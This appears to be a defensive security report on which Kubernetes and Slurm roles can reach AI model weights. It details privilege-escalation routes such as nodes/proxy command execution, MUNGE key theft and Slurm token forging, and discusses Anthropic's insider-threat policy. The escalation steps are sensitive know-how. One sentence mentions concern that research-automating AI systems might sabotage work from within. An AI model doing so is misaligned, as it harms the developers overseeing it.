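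Impersonation is harder to classify because it is also a safety measure. The Kubernetes documentation suggests giving administrators a weak account that can impersonate a stronger one, so that they don't change something by accident. But anyone who steals the weak account can also use the strong one, so both belong in the same privilege tier.

Certificates deserve extra care because a user who can both request and approve them can obtain one in the name of a system component, and that certificate will still work after an administrator removes the user's rights. Google's managed Kubernetes service rejects certificate requests for the system:masters group, according to Tenable. A similar rule elsewhere would also need to cover any other name or group that can be used to reach the weights.

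Kubernetes uses a namespace's labels to choose which pod security rules apply there. Someone who can edit those labels may be able to switch the namespace from *Restricted* to a looser policy and then start a privileged pod.

Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer way for pods to request GPUs and other devices, has an administrator mode for monitoring and troubleshooting. Kubernetes' *KEP-5018* (2025) describes this mode, which became stable in version 1.36 and gives a pod access to devices that other people's jobs are already using. Only pods in namespaces with a particular label can use it, so anyone who can add that label can open the mode to everyone who can create device requests and pods in that namespace.

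What such a pod can do with the GPU depends on the device driver. The design assumes administrators will only read from the device and leaves any enforcement to the driver. The pod may not be able to read a model out of GPU memory, but an operator should find out what their driver permits before treating the mode as harmless monitoring.

### The nodes/proxy case

Each kubelet has a web interface, usually on port 10250. Monitoring programs use it to collect measurements, logs and lists of pods. The same interface can run commands inside containers.

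According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*, a request's URL path determines which resource the kubelet checks permission for, and its HTTP method determines the verb. Some paths have their own resource, such as *nodes/metrics*, and the rest fall under *nodes/proxy*. Requests that fetch data need the *get* verb, and those that submit data need *create*. A monitoring agent with only *get* on *nodes/proxy* therefore looks read-only in a permission review.

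Many agents had the permission because they had switched kubelet ports. Kubelets used to offer the pod list and health status on a separate port that required no login. That port is now off by default, and Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024) reports that many monitoring and logging agents moved to the protected port, where listing pods required the same permission as running code in them.

On 1 November 2025, the security researcher Graham Helton reported to the Kubernetes security team that *get* was enough to run commands. The kubelet accepts commands over WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, and every WebSocket connection begins with an HTTP GET request. The kubelet checks that request for *get* permission and never checks for *create*. Anyone with this "read-only" permission and access to the kubelet's port could run commands in any pod on the node, including privileged system pods,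 from which they could gain root on the node. The cluster's audit log did not record the commands.

The security team replied on 23 January 2026 that the kubelet was working as intended and that the report would not receive a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws). Helton published his findings three days later. He had found 69 Helm charts (packages for installing software on Kubernetes) that mentioned the permission, including charts for Datadog, Elastic and Grafana agents. Some requested it only when the operator turned on certain options.

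The maintainers argued that a fix would require extra checks in both the kubelet and the API server, which would be brittle to coordinate and might miss cases. They preferred to give monitoring agents narrower permissions, so the agents would no longer need nodes/proxy. Helton answered that version 1.35 had already fixed the same mistake in the API server's own command function by adding a check for *create*. He also showed that the API server refused a command request that the kubelet accepted when it was sent there directly.

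Helton seems right about the inconsistency. If a read permission lets its holder run commands, a reviewer can't trust the verbs in a role. But the maintainers' remedy protects an operator who adopts it at least as well, because an agent with only nodes/metrics can't run commands over any protocol. However, operators have to adopt it for every agent.

The Kubernetes project strengthened its warnings two days after the disclosure, and its documentation now states that *get* on nodes/proxy is not read-only. In April 2026, Kubernetes 1.36 made the narrower permissions generally available, with separate ones for the pod list, health status and kubelet configuration. Metrics, statistics and logs already had their own permissions, so an agent that read only those never needed nodes/proxy.

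The kubelet first checks for the relevant new, narrower permission and falls back to nodes/proxy if the agent lacks it. This keeps existing agents working after an upgrade, but the upgrade removes no one's access, and an old nodes/proxy grant still lets an agent run commands in every container. To remove that access, an operator has to add the narrower permissions to each agent's role and then delete the old grant.

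Old kubelets are no longer a good reason to delay moving agents from nodes/proxy to the narrower permissions. Kubernetes 1.37 works with kubelets as old as 1.34, and the narrower permissions have been on by default since 1.33. Some agents may have trouble switching because they need functions that remain under nodes/proxy, such as running commands. Those agents need the same protection as node administrators.

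In the meantime, a firewall that lets only the API server and approved agents reach port 10250 would help, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has taken over an approved agent. In the example cluster, the monitoring agent runs on every node, and all its copies share one service account. An attacker who stole a token from one copy could use it to run commands in the serving containers on other nodes, where the full 2 TB of weights is readable.

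The kubelet's defaults are worse than this, because they accept anonymous requests and allow all of them. Most Kubernetes providers change these defaults, but on a cluster that an organization built itself, somebody should check the settings on every node.

### Listing everyone who can reach the weights

An access inventory should name every person and program that could reach the weights, along with the route each would use. A list of role holders is only the starting point, because Kubernetes permissions combine. The procedure below starts with the weights and works outward.

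1. List the nodes that hold or can mount the weights, the namespaces that contain their volumes and keys, and the service accounts that can fetch them.
2. Find every system that authorizes requests. Datadog Security Labs' *kubernetes security fundamentals part 4* warns that a cluster keeps no central record of all authorization rules. A cloud provider's access system or an authorization webhook may grant rights that don't appear in RBAC.
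3. Collect all roles and bindings, and mark each one that contains a permission from the table above. Include nodes/checkpoint, which covers the kubelet's container snapshots. Mark wildcards too, since they cover even kinds of object that don't exist yet.
4. Replace each group with its current members, and search certificates and credential files for system:masters.
5. Follow the combinations. If someone can create pods in a namespace, add the rights of every service account in it, then see what those rights reach. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.
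6. Add the routes that bypass the API server, and record who controls each of them.
7. Repeat the exercise on a schedule and whenever somebody installs an add-on.

The fifth step usually changes the result most. Suppose a researcher has the *edit* role only in the "tools" namespace, which contains no weights. A program in "tools" uses a service account that can read secrets throughout the cluster. The researcher can start a pod as that account, read the storage token in the serving namespace and use it to download the model. A reviewer who checked only the researcher's role and the list of people with access to the serving namespace would miss this.

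The Kubernetes command `auth can-i` reports whether a given identity may perform a given action. It works with every authorization system the cluster uses, so it is good for checking individual entries. It doesn't check combinations of permissions, and it would correctly report that the researcher can't read secrets in the serving namespace. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, publishes a free tool, rbac-police, that searches for risky RBAC permissions.

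The routes in the sixth step include *etcd*, the control plane's database. Any certificate that etcd accepts normally gives full access to its contents, even one meant only for health checks. Backup software often has a certificate that etcd accepts. On each node, the kubelet starts containers through a local connection called the container runtime's socket, and any program with access to that socket can start its own containers.

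The kubelet also starts *static pods* from files in a folder on the node, without going through the API server. Anyone who can write to that folder can run a pod that mounts the node's disk, and in some cases the pod won't appear in the API. A bug allowed static pods to read secrets from the cluster, which they aren't supposed to do. Kubernetes (2026) announced that version 1.37 would fix it.

The pod snapshots planned for version 1.37 arrived as an alpha feature and need support from the container runtime. If an operator has turned them on, the inventory needs to include everyone who can create a PodCheckpoint object. By design, these users need no permission on the kubelet, so a search for nodes/proxy or nodes/checkpoint won't find them.

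Old bindings can also make the inventory inaccurate. When an organization deletes a user, that user's bindings may remain, and a new user with the same name inherits the rights. Add-ons can also extend the built-in *admin*, *edit* and *view* roles by adding labelled rules, so these roles may permit more than their standard descriptions list.

Access inventories most often miss software. Monitoring agents are the clearest example because their permissions can look read-only, but other agents on the nodes can be just as powerful. Unit 42's *Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms* examined the programs that Kubernetes platforms installed on every node. In half of the platforms, these programs had administrator-equivalent credentials, so an attacker who escaped from one container could take over the cluster. All the platforms have since fixed the problem, but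 Unit 42 warns that third-party add-ons can reintroduce it.

RBAC has no built-in way to limit an agent to the node it runs on. If each copy of an agent needs to update its own node, every copy gets permission to update all nodes. Unit 42 showed that an attacker could use this to make Kubernetes move a chosen pod onto a node they already controlled. If that pod served a model, the weights would end up on the attacker's node too. Microsoft's managed service blocked this route with an admission webhook that checks which node an agent runs on and rejects changes to any other.

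Storage drivers are easy to overlook because their work has little to do with running models. A driver that creates volumes on request needs permission to create persistent volumes, which can also expose a node's disk. The driver often has credentials for the storage system, and the part that runs on each node usually needs root privileges to mount file systems. An attacker who controls the driver may be able to read every checkpoint on the volumes it can attach, in any namespace.

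Deployment controllers can add the most people to the list of those who can read the weights. These programs watch a code repository and install whatever configuration appears there, often with cluster-admin rights so that they can install anything. Anyone who can approve a change in the repository can then use those rights without a Kubernetes account. Suppose six administrators and one deployment controller have cluster-admin, and thirty other engineers can approve changes. Thirty-six people can then reach the weights, although RBAC lists only seven identities with cluster-admin.

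## How Slurm roles lead to the weights

People often use "Slurm operator" for anyone who looks after a Slurm queue, from a team leader who sets limits for one group to someone with root on the machine that runs slurmctld, the central manager. In Slurm, Operator is the name of only one privilege level.

Slurm schedules each job, but the job runs as the Linux user who submitted it and can open only the files that user can open. A Slurm role therefore leads to the weights only if its holder can run a job as a user who can read them, get their own code to run as root on a node, or find a credential for the storage.

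### Coordinators and Operators

SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three special permission levels: Coordinator, Operator and Administrator. Slurm records all three in its accounting database, where an *account* is a team or project that jobs are charged to, not a Linux login.

A Coordinator manages one Slurm account. They can add users and sub-accounts, change limits (though not above those of the parent account), and cancel or requeue the account's jobs. None of these powers gives anyone access to files. If a Coordinator adds a colleague to the Slurm account "training", the colleague's jobs still run under their own Linux user ID, so the colleague still can't read the checkpoints of the Linux user "training".

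This protection fails if a site relies on Slurm accounts alone. Suppose only members of the "training" account may use the training nodes, and someone makes the checkpoint directory readable to every Linux user, assuming that only the training team can reach it. The account's Coordinator can then give people access to the weights by adding them to the account.

An Operator can add, change or remove any user or account in the database and can appoint other Operators without an Administrator's involvement. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the database records these changes and who made them. Operators also see job data that a privacy setting hides from ordinary users, and they manage reservations, which set nodes aside for chosen people.

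Slurm's Operator level gives no access to files, but an Operator can read other people's batch scripts, which tell Slurm what a job should do. According to Slurm's manual, quoted in a Stack Overflow answer about recovering a script deleted while its job was still running, the job's owner, an Operator or an Administrator can retrieve the script. If a researcher has pasted a storage token into the script, an Operator can use the token to download the weights without running a job.

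Some sites keep these scripts for longer. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* describes options that store each job's script and environment variables in the accounting database, and a plugin that writes the environment to the system log. If a site turns these on, people who can read the database, its backups or the logs may find tokens there too.

Reservations are less of a concern, but they could help an attacker who already knows how to escape from a container. With an Operator's rights, the attacker could choose which node to escape on.

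### Administrators

An Administrator has all of an Operator's database rights and can also alter anything on the controller as if they were root or SlurmUser, the account that runs slurmctld. They mostly do this with the scontrol command, which changes jobs, nodes, partitions and configuration. Most of its functions work only for root or an Administrator, according to SchedMD's *scontrol*.

Many people conclude that a Slurm Administrator is root on the cluster. That goes further than the documentation, which gives Administrators power over what the controller manages, not over Linux files. An Administrator with no other rights can admit themselves to any partition, but their job will run as their own user and can't open the checkpoints. They need a further step:

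- **Editing what the nodes run.** If the Administrator can also change Slurm's configuration file or the scripts it names, they can run code as root on every node. Many can, because the same people maintain the cluster, but this right comes from the site and not from Slurm.
- **Changing someone else's job.** An Administrator can alter jobs that are waiting to start. If a training job loads programs or settings from a place the Administrator can influence, their code may run as the "training" user. This depends on how the team writes its jobs.
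- **Logging in to Slurm as someone else.** SchedMD names only root and SlurmUser as able to issue login tokens for other users. Since Administrators can otherwise act on the controller as SlurmUser, a site should test whether its version of Slurm refuses them.

Until a site has checked all three, it should assume that its Administrators can reach the weights.

### The SlurmUser account and login tokens

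SlurmUser is usually an account named "slurm". It is an ordinary Linux account that can't open other users' checkpoints, but within Slurm it has almost the same privileges as root.

Braun (2020), in *slurm account security questions*, asked how to secure this account, and SchedMD's support staff recommended giving it no password and no login shell. They saw little reason for anyone to log in as "slurm", because named people can hold the administrative rights instead. For working with the log files, they suggested root or sudo, a tool that runs a command as another user. A site that follows this advice should limit the sudo rule to those files, because a rule that allows any command gives everyone who may read the logs SlurmUser's powers as well.

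One of these powers is issuing login tokens. Slurm can accept JSON Web Tokens, signed statements of a user's identity that programs often use to submit jobs through Slurm's web interface. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* explains that users can request tokens for themselves, while root and SlurmUser can issue them for anyone. SchedMD equates the power to create tokens with having root on the whole cluster. Someone who can run commands as SlurmUser can issue a token for "training" and use it to submit a job that copies the checkpoints.

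Tokens last 30 minutes by default. A site can set a maximum lifetime or stop ordinary users from creating tokens, but neither restriction applies to SlurmUser.

Anyone who obtains the signing key can also create tokens for any user. SchedMD advises keeping this key on the controller only, readable by nobody but SlurmUser and root. Other systems can have the same power:

- **A login proxy.** Some sites put a proxy in front of Slurm's web interface. The proxy holds a token for SlurmUser or root and tells Slurm which user each request comes from, so whoever controls the proxy can act as any user.
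- **A company identity service.** Slurm can trust tokens signed by a service such as Keycloak, whose administrators may not appear in Slurm's database at all. The site also chooses which field of the token contains the username. If people can edit that field in their own profile, they may be able to take another user's name.
- **A cloud secret store.** In Amazon's managed Slurm service, AWS keeps the signing key in its Secrets Manager. Anyone with permission to read that secret can sign a token, and can choose the user ID and groups written in it.
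- **A script that issues tokens.** In SchedMD's *Question about JWT authentication* (2021), support staff suggested turning off token creation for users and having a trusted script issue tokens as SlurmUser. This lets a site enforce its own rules, but anyone who can edit the script can remove them.

### Why slurmd runs as root, and who controls it

The node daemon, slurmd, needs root to run each job as the user who submitted it. If slurmd runs as another user, every job runs as that user, and researchers could read each other's files. Running slurmd as root is therefore safer on a shared cluster, but it gives root on the GPU nodes to anyone who controls what slurmd executes.

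Much of that control lies in Slurm's configuration file, slurm.conf. It names a *prolog* script, which slurmd runs before a job (to check the GPUs, for example), and an *epilog* script, which runs afterwards and may stop processes the user left behind. Both normally run as root. The file also names the directory from which Slurm loads plugins, and a plugin loaded into slurmd has all of slurmd's rights.

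Every Slurm user needs to be able to read slurm.conf, so an audit should look for people who can change it. The file can include other files, which need the same protection. The Technical University of Denmark's guide *Slurm configuration* describes a "configless" mode in which nodes fetch their configuration from the controller, so an edit there can reach all of them. At sites that instead copy the file to each node from a code repository, people who can approve changes in the repository have the same power as those who approve changes for a Kubernetes deployment controller.

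A change to slurm.conf usually takes effect when someone restarts the daemons or makes them reload the file. A change to an existing prolog script needs no restart or reload, because slurmd runs the new version when the next job starts.

Storing these scripts on a shared file system can be dangerous. If the share relies on numeric user IDs and the nodes can write to it, root on any node can switch to the account that owns the prolog and edit the script. Every other node then runs the edited version as root.

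Slurm can also run scripts as the job's owner. In a training job, these scripts can still read the checkpoints, because the owner is the "training" user, who has read access without being root.

SchedMD also warns that if the installer's default file permissions are too loose, the new directories for Slurm's programs and libraries will be writable by everyone. Any researcher with access to such a node could then replace code that slurmd later runs as root.

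### The key on every machine

By default, Slurm's components authenticate through MUNGE, a service that runs on each machine. MUNGE creates and checks credentials with a secret key shared by every machine in the cluster. SchedMD warns that people with root on a workstation set up to submit jobs could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. The same is true of people with root on login nodes or GPU nodes.

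On a Slurm cluster, someone with root on one node can therefore usually get root on the others. In the example cluster, one training node holds only 0.8 percent of the weights in GPU memory. An attacker with root there could use the key to start jobs as root on all 128 training nodes, and on the serving nodes too if Slurm manages them. Slurm can refuse jobs from root, but the attacker could then submit them as the user "training".

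Since version 23.11, Slurm has offered its own authentication method, auth/slurm, as an alternative to MUNGE. Like MUNGE, it needs a shared key on every machine that runs a Slurm daemon, so root on any of them can still act as any user. Its key file belongs to SlurmUser, while MUNGE normally keeps its key under a separate account, so switching makes SlurmUser slightly more powerful.

Root on the controller can read these keys, act as SlurmUser and edit the configuration. The controller usually has no GPUs and may hold no weights, so an access review of only the GPU nodes would miss it.

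### Flaws that removed the distinctions

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Slurm's and MUNGE's developers announced three flaws that let people move from a weak role to a much stronger one.

On 7 May 2025, Tim Wickberg, then SchedMD's chief technology officer, announced a fix for the first, CVE-2025-43904. A mistake in the accounting system had allowed a Coordinator to promote a user to Administrator. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 4.2 out of 10. That score is too low for a cluster that holds valuable weights and whose team leaders are Coordinators, though it may be reasonable for a typical cluster.

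The second flaw was in MUNGE. Dunlap (2026), who maintains MUNGE, reported in *CVE-2026-25506* on 10 February that a user on the same machine could send MUNGE's daemon a malformed message and extract key material from its memory. The attacker could then impersonate any user, including root, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*. The attacker needed no Slurm role, only a way to run a program on a machine with MUNGE. Versions 0.5 through 0.5.17 had the flaw, and 0.5.18 fixed it. Dunlap knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

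Wickberg, who now directs Slurm development at NVIDIA, told sites to treat the flaw as if it gave every local user root access. Clusters using auth/slurm were not affected, but he advised against switching to it as a quick fix, because a site can't safely change the authentication method while jobs are running.

Dunlap advised sites to schedule maintenance and generate a new key after installing the fix. Wickberg recommended against this for sites that installed the fix promptly, because the key can't be replaced safely on a running cluster. Dunlap's advice seems better where the weights are valuable, because the fix doesn't invalidate a key that someone stole earlier, and a site can't be sure that nobody found the flaw before the announcement. A training run that saves a checkpoint just before the shutdown loses little beyond the downtime.

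The third flaw, CVE-2026-65140, let an Operator alter Administrator accounts through the accounting database. Wickberg announced a fix in September 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-65140* shows a fix for Debian 13 but lists the package in Debian 12 as still vulnerable. A site that installs Slurm from its Linux distribution should therefore check that the package includes this fix.

The same release fixed a flaw in sbcast, Slurm's tool for copying a file to all of a job's nodes. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* explains that users could alter their list of groups during a transfer and write to places they normally couldn't. This would be especially serious on a cluster where a staff group can edit the prolog script.

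Suppose a site has 5 Administrators, 12 Operators and 30 Coordinators. If it had installed neither of the two accounting fixes, the Operators and Coordinators might also have been able to gain an Administrator's rights, raising the number of people with those rights from 5 to as many as 47.

### Slurm on top of Kubernetes

Some organizations run Slurm's daemons inside Kubernetes pods, for instance with Slinky, a set of tools from Slurm's developers. Researchers can keep using Slurm's commands, while Kubernetes starts the daemons and replaces any that fail.

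On such a cluster, the Kubernetes administrator outranks every Slurm role. A cluster-admin can open a shell in the controller's pod, change the software that the slurmd pods run, or bypass Slurm by starting a privileged pod on the node. None of this requires an entry in Slurm's accounting database, so Slurm's records may not show it.

Weaker Kubernetes permissions can be enough too, because Slurm's authentication and token-signing keys are typically stored as Kubernetes secrets. Anyone who can read secrets in Slurm's namespace, or create pods there that mount them, could act as any Slurm user.

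Slurm roles don't give their holders Kubernetes permissions. A person who gets root through Slurm is root inside slurmd's container, and whether they can take over the node depends on the pod's privileges. But jobs run in that container, so it normally has the checkpoint storage attached, and root may be able to read the weights from inside it.

An auditor could confuse Slinky's slurm-operator with Slurm's Operator level. In Kubernetes, an *operator* is a program that manages an application. Slinky's creates and changes Slurm's pods, which makes it far more powerful than a person with Slurm's Operator level.

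### Slurm roles and their routes to the weights

The table assumes that the site has fixed the flaws above.

| Role | Direct rights | Route to the weights | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Manages the users, limits and jobs of one Slurm account | Admits someone to nodes where the weights are readable | File permissions don't protect the weights |
| Operator | Manages all Slurm accounts and reservations; sees hidden job data; appoints Operators | Finds a storage token in a batch script, or admits someone as a Coordinator could | Users put tokens in scripts, or file permissions don't protect the weights |
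| Administrator | Alters anything the controller manages | Runs code as root or as the "training" user | Can edit configuration or scripts, influence another user's job, or issue tokens for others |
| SlurmUser | Runs the controller; issues tokens for any user | Submits a job as "training" | The site uses tokens, or auth/slurm with its key readable to SlurmUser |
| Controller of a token key, login proxy or identity service | Decides which user a request comes from | Submits a job as "training" | Slurm accepts its tokens and the person can reach the controller |
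| Editor of slurm.conf, node scripts or plugins | Decides what slurmd executes | Runs code as root on the GPU nodes | slurmd runs as root, as it normally does |
| Root on the controller | Everything on that machine, including keys and configuration | Uses the keys to run jobs as root or as "training" | None on a normal cluster |
| Root on another machine with the shared key | Everything on that machine | Forges a credential and runs jobs elsewhere | The machine can reach Slurm's daemons |
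| Kubernetes cluster-admin, with Slurm in pods | Every action on every Kubernetes object | Takes over Slurm's pods or the nodes beneath them | No file-based policy or authorization webhook prevents it |

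## Deciding whether these roles belong in the highest tier

Almost every role on a GPU cluster has some route to the weights if enough other things go wrong. If an organization put all of these roles in its highest privilege tier, that tier would include most of its technical staff and dozens of programs. The organization needs a way to separate the roles that are enough on their own to obtain the weights from those that provide a route only if something else fails.

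As a workable test, a role belongs in the highest tier if its holder, acting alone, could obtain a full readable copy of the weights before anyone could intervene. The holder is whoever controls the account at the time, so the test covers a thief with a stolen password as well as a dishonest employee. A role that needs a second person's approval doesn't meet the test, unless its holder can change the approval system. Encrypted files don't count as a readable copy if the holder can't get the key.

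Whether anyone could intervene depends mostly on how long the copying takes. Sending the 2 TB out over a 1-gigabit line takes about four and a half hours, so a security team that reliably notices and cuts the connection within an hour would limit the loss to less than a quarter of the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists limits on outbound traffic first among ten notable controls.

Defenders may have less time than the size of the original file would allow, because a thief with root on a serving node could shrink the file before sending it by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and often still works well. Sending it over the same line would take about 67 minutes, or 11 hours if the line were limited to 100 megabits per second.

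Limiting network speed doesn't help if the role's holder can take a storage token or decryption key that works elsewhere, or can remove the limit or turn off the alarm. Root can disable a node's audit log, and a cluster-admin can often delete the monitoring software. For these two roles, it is safest to assume that nobody will intervene, unless the limit and the alarm are on equipment the holder doesn't control.

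### Results for six roles

| Role | Meets the test on a typical cluster? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster-admin | Yes | Rules the holder can't edit that keep them away from the serving nodes, the storage and the keys |
| Slurm Administrator | Usually | No way to edit what the nodes run, influence another user's job or issue tokens for others |
| Slurm Operator | No | Storage tokens in batch scripts, or weight files that every user can read |
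| Root on one training node | Yes, through the checkpoint directory | Storage that refuses the node full checkpoints, and no key on the node that works on other machines |
| Root on one serving node | Yes | Hardware that keeps root out of the program's memory |
| Monitoring account | Yes with nodes/proxy, no with only nodes/metrics | Root or memory-reading rights for the agent on serving nodes |

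Role titles are a poor guide to these results. On many clusters the monitoring account can run commands in the serving containers, while a Slurm Operator can't open any weight files, even though "Operator" sounds more powerful.

Root on one training node is the hardest role to classify. Once the storage system blocks access to full checkpoints, someone with root has only that node's 0.8 percent of the model. Capturing the rest during training would require tampering with the running job, which defenders could detect. That seems enough to keep the role out of the highest tier, though the node still needs close monitoring.

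Many administrators have root on all 128 training nodes, which meets the test even after this change. The tier therefore depends on how many nodes a person can reach at once and what they can do on each.

### Control of the host

The argument for putting cluster administrators in the highest tier is that whoever controls a machine controls everything that runs on it. Microsoft reached this conclusion years ago about *domain controllers*, the servers that run its Active Directory software. Most large companies use Active Directory to manage their Windows accounts. The domain controllers hold the password data for the whole company and control who may log in to what.

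Microsoft's tier model divides a company's systems into three tiers. Tier 0 contains the domain controllers and every account, group and machine that directly or indirectly controls them. Tier 1 contains other servers and business applications, and Tier 2 contains staff computers. Tier 0 administrators must not log in to machines in the lower tiers, where an attacker could steal their credentials. In 2020, Microsoft replaced the model with one that also covers cloud services, and Tier 0 became part of a larger "control plane".

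Domain controllers often run as virtual machines. The administrator of the physical host may have no Active Directory account but can still copy the virtual machine's disk, which contains the password data. Microsoft advises treating that person as equivalent to a domain administrator, which puts them in Tier 0.

The administrator of a serving node is in much the same position. A company whose password data is stolen can reset every password, at great expense, but it has no comparable remedy for stolen weights, so the case for strict treatment is in one respect stronger here.

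The precedent fits less well on scale. Even a very large company can put its domain controllers on a few dedicated hosts and have a small team run them. An AI developer with a popular model may need hundreds of serving nodes, each with a full copy of the weights, and may have hundreds of people repairing them.

### What a large tier costs

Opponents of strict treatment argue that a tier with hundreds of members protects little. Separate work machines are expensive and second approvals take time, so a company that has to provide both for three hundred people will soon start making exceptions. The chance that at least one account is compromised also rises quickly with the number of accounts. If each account independently had a 1 percent chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 18 percent in a tier of 20 and 87 percent in a tier of 200.

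This is a good reason to let fewer than 200 people copy the model, but it doesn't justify putting those people in a lower tier. Relabeling them doesn't change the 87 percent, and the weaker controls of a lower tier would probably raise each account's own risk.

Strict controls also slow on-call work. In the example cluster, a training node fails about every day and a half, and the whole job may stop until someone fixes or replaces the node. Suppose finding a second approver or fetching a separate laptop adds 20 minutes to every repair, and a GPU costs $3 an hour. With 1,024 GPUs idle, each delay would cost about $1,000, or about $235,000 a year for 230 failures. That is less than 1 percent of the GPUs' annual cost of $27 million. The estimate is probably too high, because spare nodes and automatic repairs deal with some failures before a person is needed.

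Cost is therefore a weak objection. A more serious one is that tired people find ways around slow controls. If approval at three in the morning takes 40 minutes, technicians may share a credential or leave a privileged session open for the next shift. The organization could then be less secure than before, despite its stricter rules.

The test already allows for roles that reach only fragments of the model, but an organization should check that these roles can't reach more.

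### Shrinking the role

Both arguments assume the role's current permissions are fixed. An organization can also remove permissions until the role no longer meets the test, then leave it in a lower tier. A monitoring agent can still collect measurements without permission to run commands, and a training node can still save its share of each checkpoint without permission to read other nodes' shares. Staff keep most of their tools, but an attacker who takes over one of their accounts no longer gets the model.

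Microsoft offered something similar for domain controllers in 2016, when it introduced shielded virtual machines, which have encrypted disks and restrict the host administrator's access to their contents. Microsoft has since stopped developing the feature, but the idea is sound. If host administrators can't read what is on the host, there is less reason to treat them as domain administrators.

Root on a serving node is the hardest role to restrict, because root can by design read other programs' memory. Without special hardware, an organization can only limit how many people have it and for how long. These people belong in the highest tier, and its strict controls are much easier to tolerate when they apply to ten people rather than three hundred.

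RAND's 2024 recommendations support the same conclusion. RAND urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and to authorize fewer people to use them. It also recommended hardening the interfaces people use to access the model and setting up a programme against insider threats.

For cluster staff, consolidating copies of the weights onto fewer systems probably matters most. Every system that holds a copy adds its own administrators, backup software and monitoring agents to the list of people and software that can read the weights, so removing an unnecessary copy removes them too. When applying RAND's advice on the number of people with access, the developer should also count everyone who can read the weights in practice, not only those on the authorized list.

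### Anthropic's definition of an insider

A dispute about Anthropic's security policy depended on the same distinction between authorized and effective access. The 2025 versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 Security Standard applied to models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal model weights, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

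Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, used a footnote to narrow the promise about employees. The footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. It called insiders without such access "basic", and Anthropic still promised robust controls against them. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

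Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It mainly worried that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model and use it to make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected that risk. It also worried that AI systems that automate research might sabotage the company's work from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

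Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He suspected that Anthropic might not have met the old standard, though he listed several ways it could have. He acknowledged that other AI companies had weaker commitments.

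Greenblatt's main complaint was that outsiders couldn't tell how many people the footnote excluded, because Anthropic hadn't explained "systems that process model weights". He guessed that the phrase covered every employee who could work with the weights without going through a secure, restricted interface, possibly a large share of the technical staff. If so, he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against criminal groups either, because such groups typically break in by taking over an employee's account.

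That last point is the strongest for cluster administrators. If a company's defences would not stop a dishonest technician, they may not stop an outsider with that technician's credentials. The two risks aren't identical, because controls such as hardware login keys make credentials harder to steal. But they overlap too much for a company to exclude one and promise protection against the other.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, extended the argument to cloud providers. Claude ran in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had just added Microsoft. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team inside one of these three companies, with a senior executive's support, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights and could extract the weights. He concluded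 that Anthropic was violating its own policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

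Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He understood "insiders" to include people at partner companies who had authorized access. Habryka replied that this would exclude roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had consulted had assumed 50 to 100. Neither figure came from a count by Anthropic. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

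He then explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked colleagues but still wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines without authorization would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he wasn't confident of that.

Whether Anthropic promised to protect the weights from cluster administrators depends on which of these readings is right. A technician might have root on a serving node but no authorization to use the weights. Under the footnote's wording, the technician has access to a system that processes weights, so Anthropic did not promise to stop them. Under Karnofsky's reading, the technician is a basic insider, and Anthropic promised robust controls against them. Habryka's reading of "systems" fits the text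 better, and root's powers on an ordinary Linux machine give little support to Karnofsky's guess. Karnofsky's version would be the more demanding promise, because Anthropic would have to protect the weights from many of the people who maintain the machines.

The footnote's group is also wider than the group that meets the tier test. According to Anthropic (2026), the company planned in October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and grant temporary access with another employee's approval. An employee who can only request such access, not approve it, doesn't meet the test but is still a sophisticated insider under the footnote. A company that replaces standing access with approved requests may become much safer without shrinking the group it has excluded.

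Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and no longer defines insiders in its main text; the definition is now in the company's risk reports. Karnofsky had said he would argue for clearer wording, but the February report again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights" and put them out of scope.

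Anthropic's reason had changed, however. In 2025, it argued that the risks at this level did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against such insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. The newer explanation is more candid and gives outsiders a better idea of how far the protection extends.

These insiders were still out of scope in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's latest risk report. In the risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop these insiders or state attackers who use new chains of software flaws.

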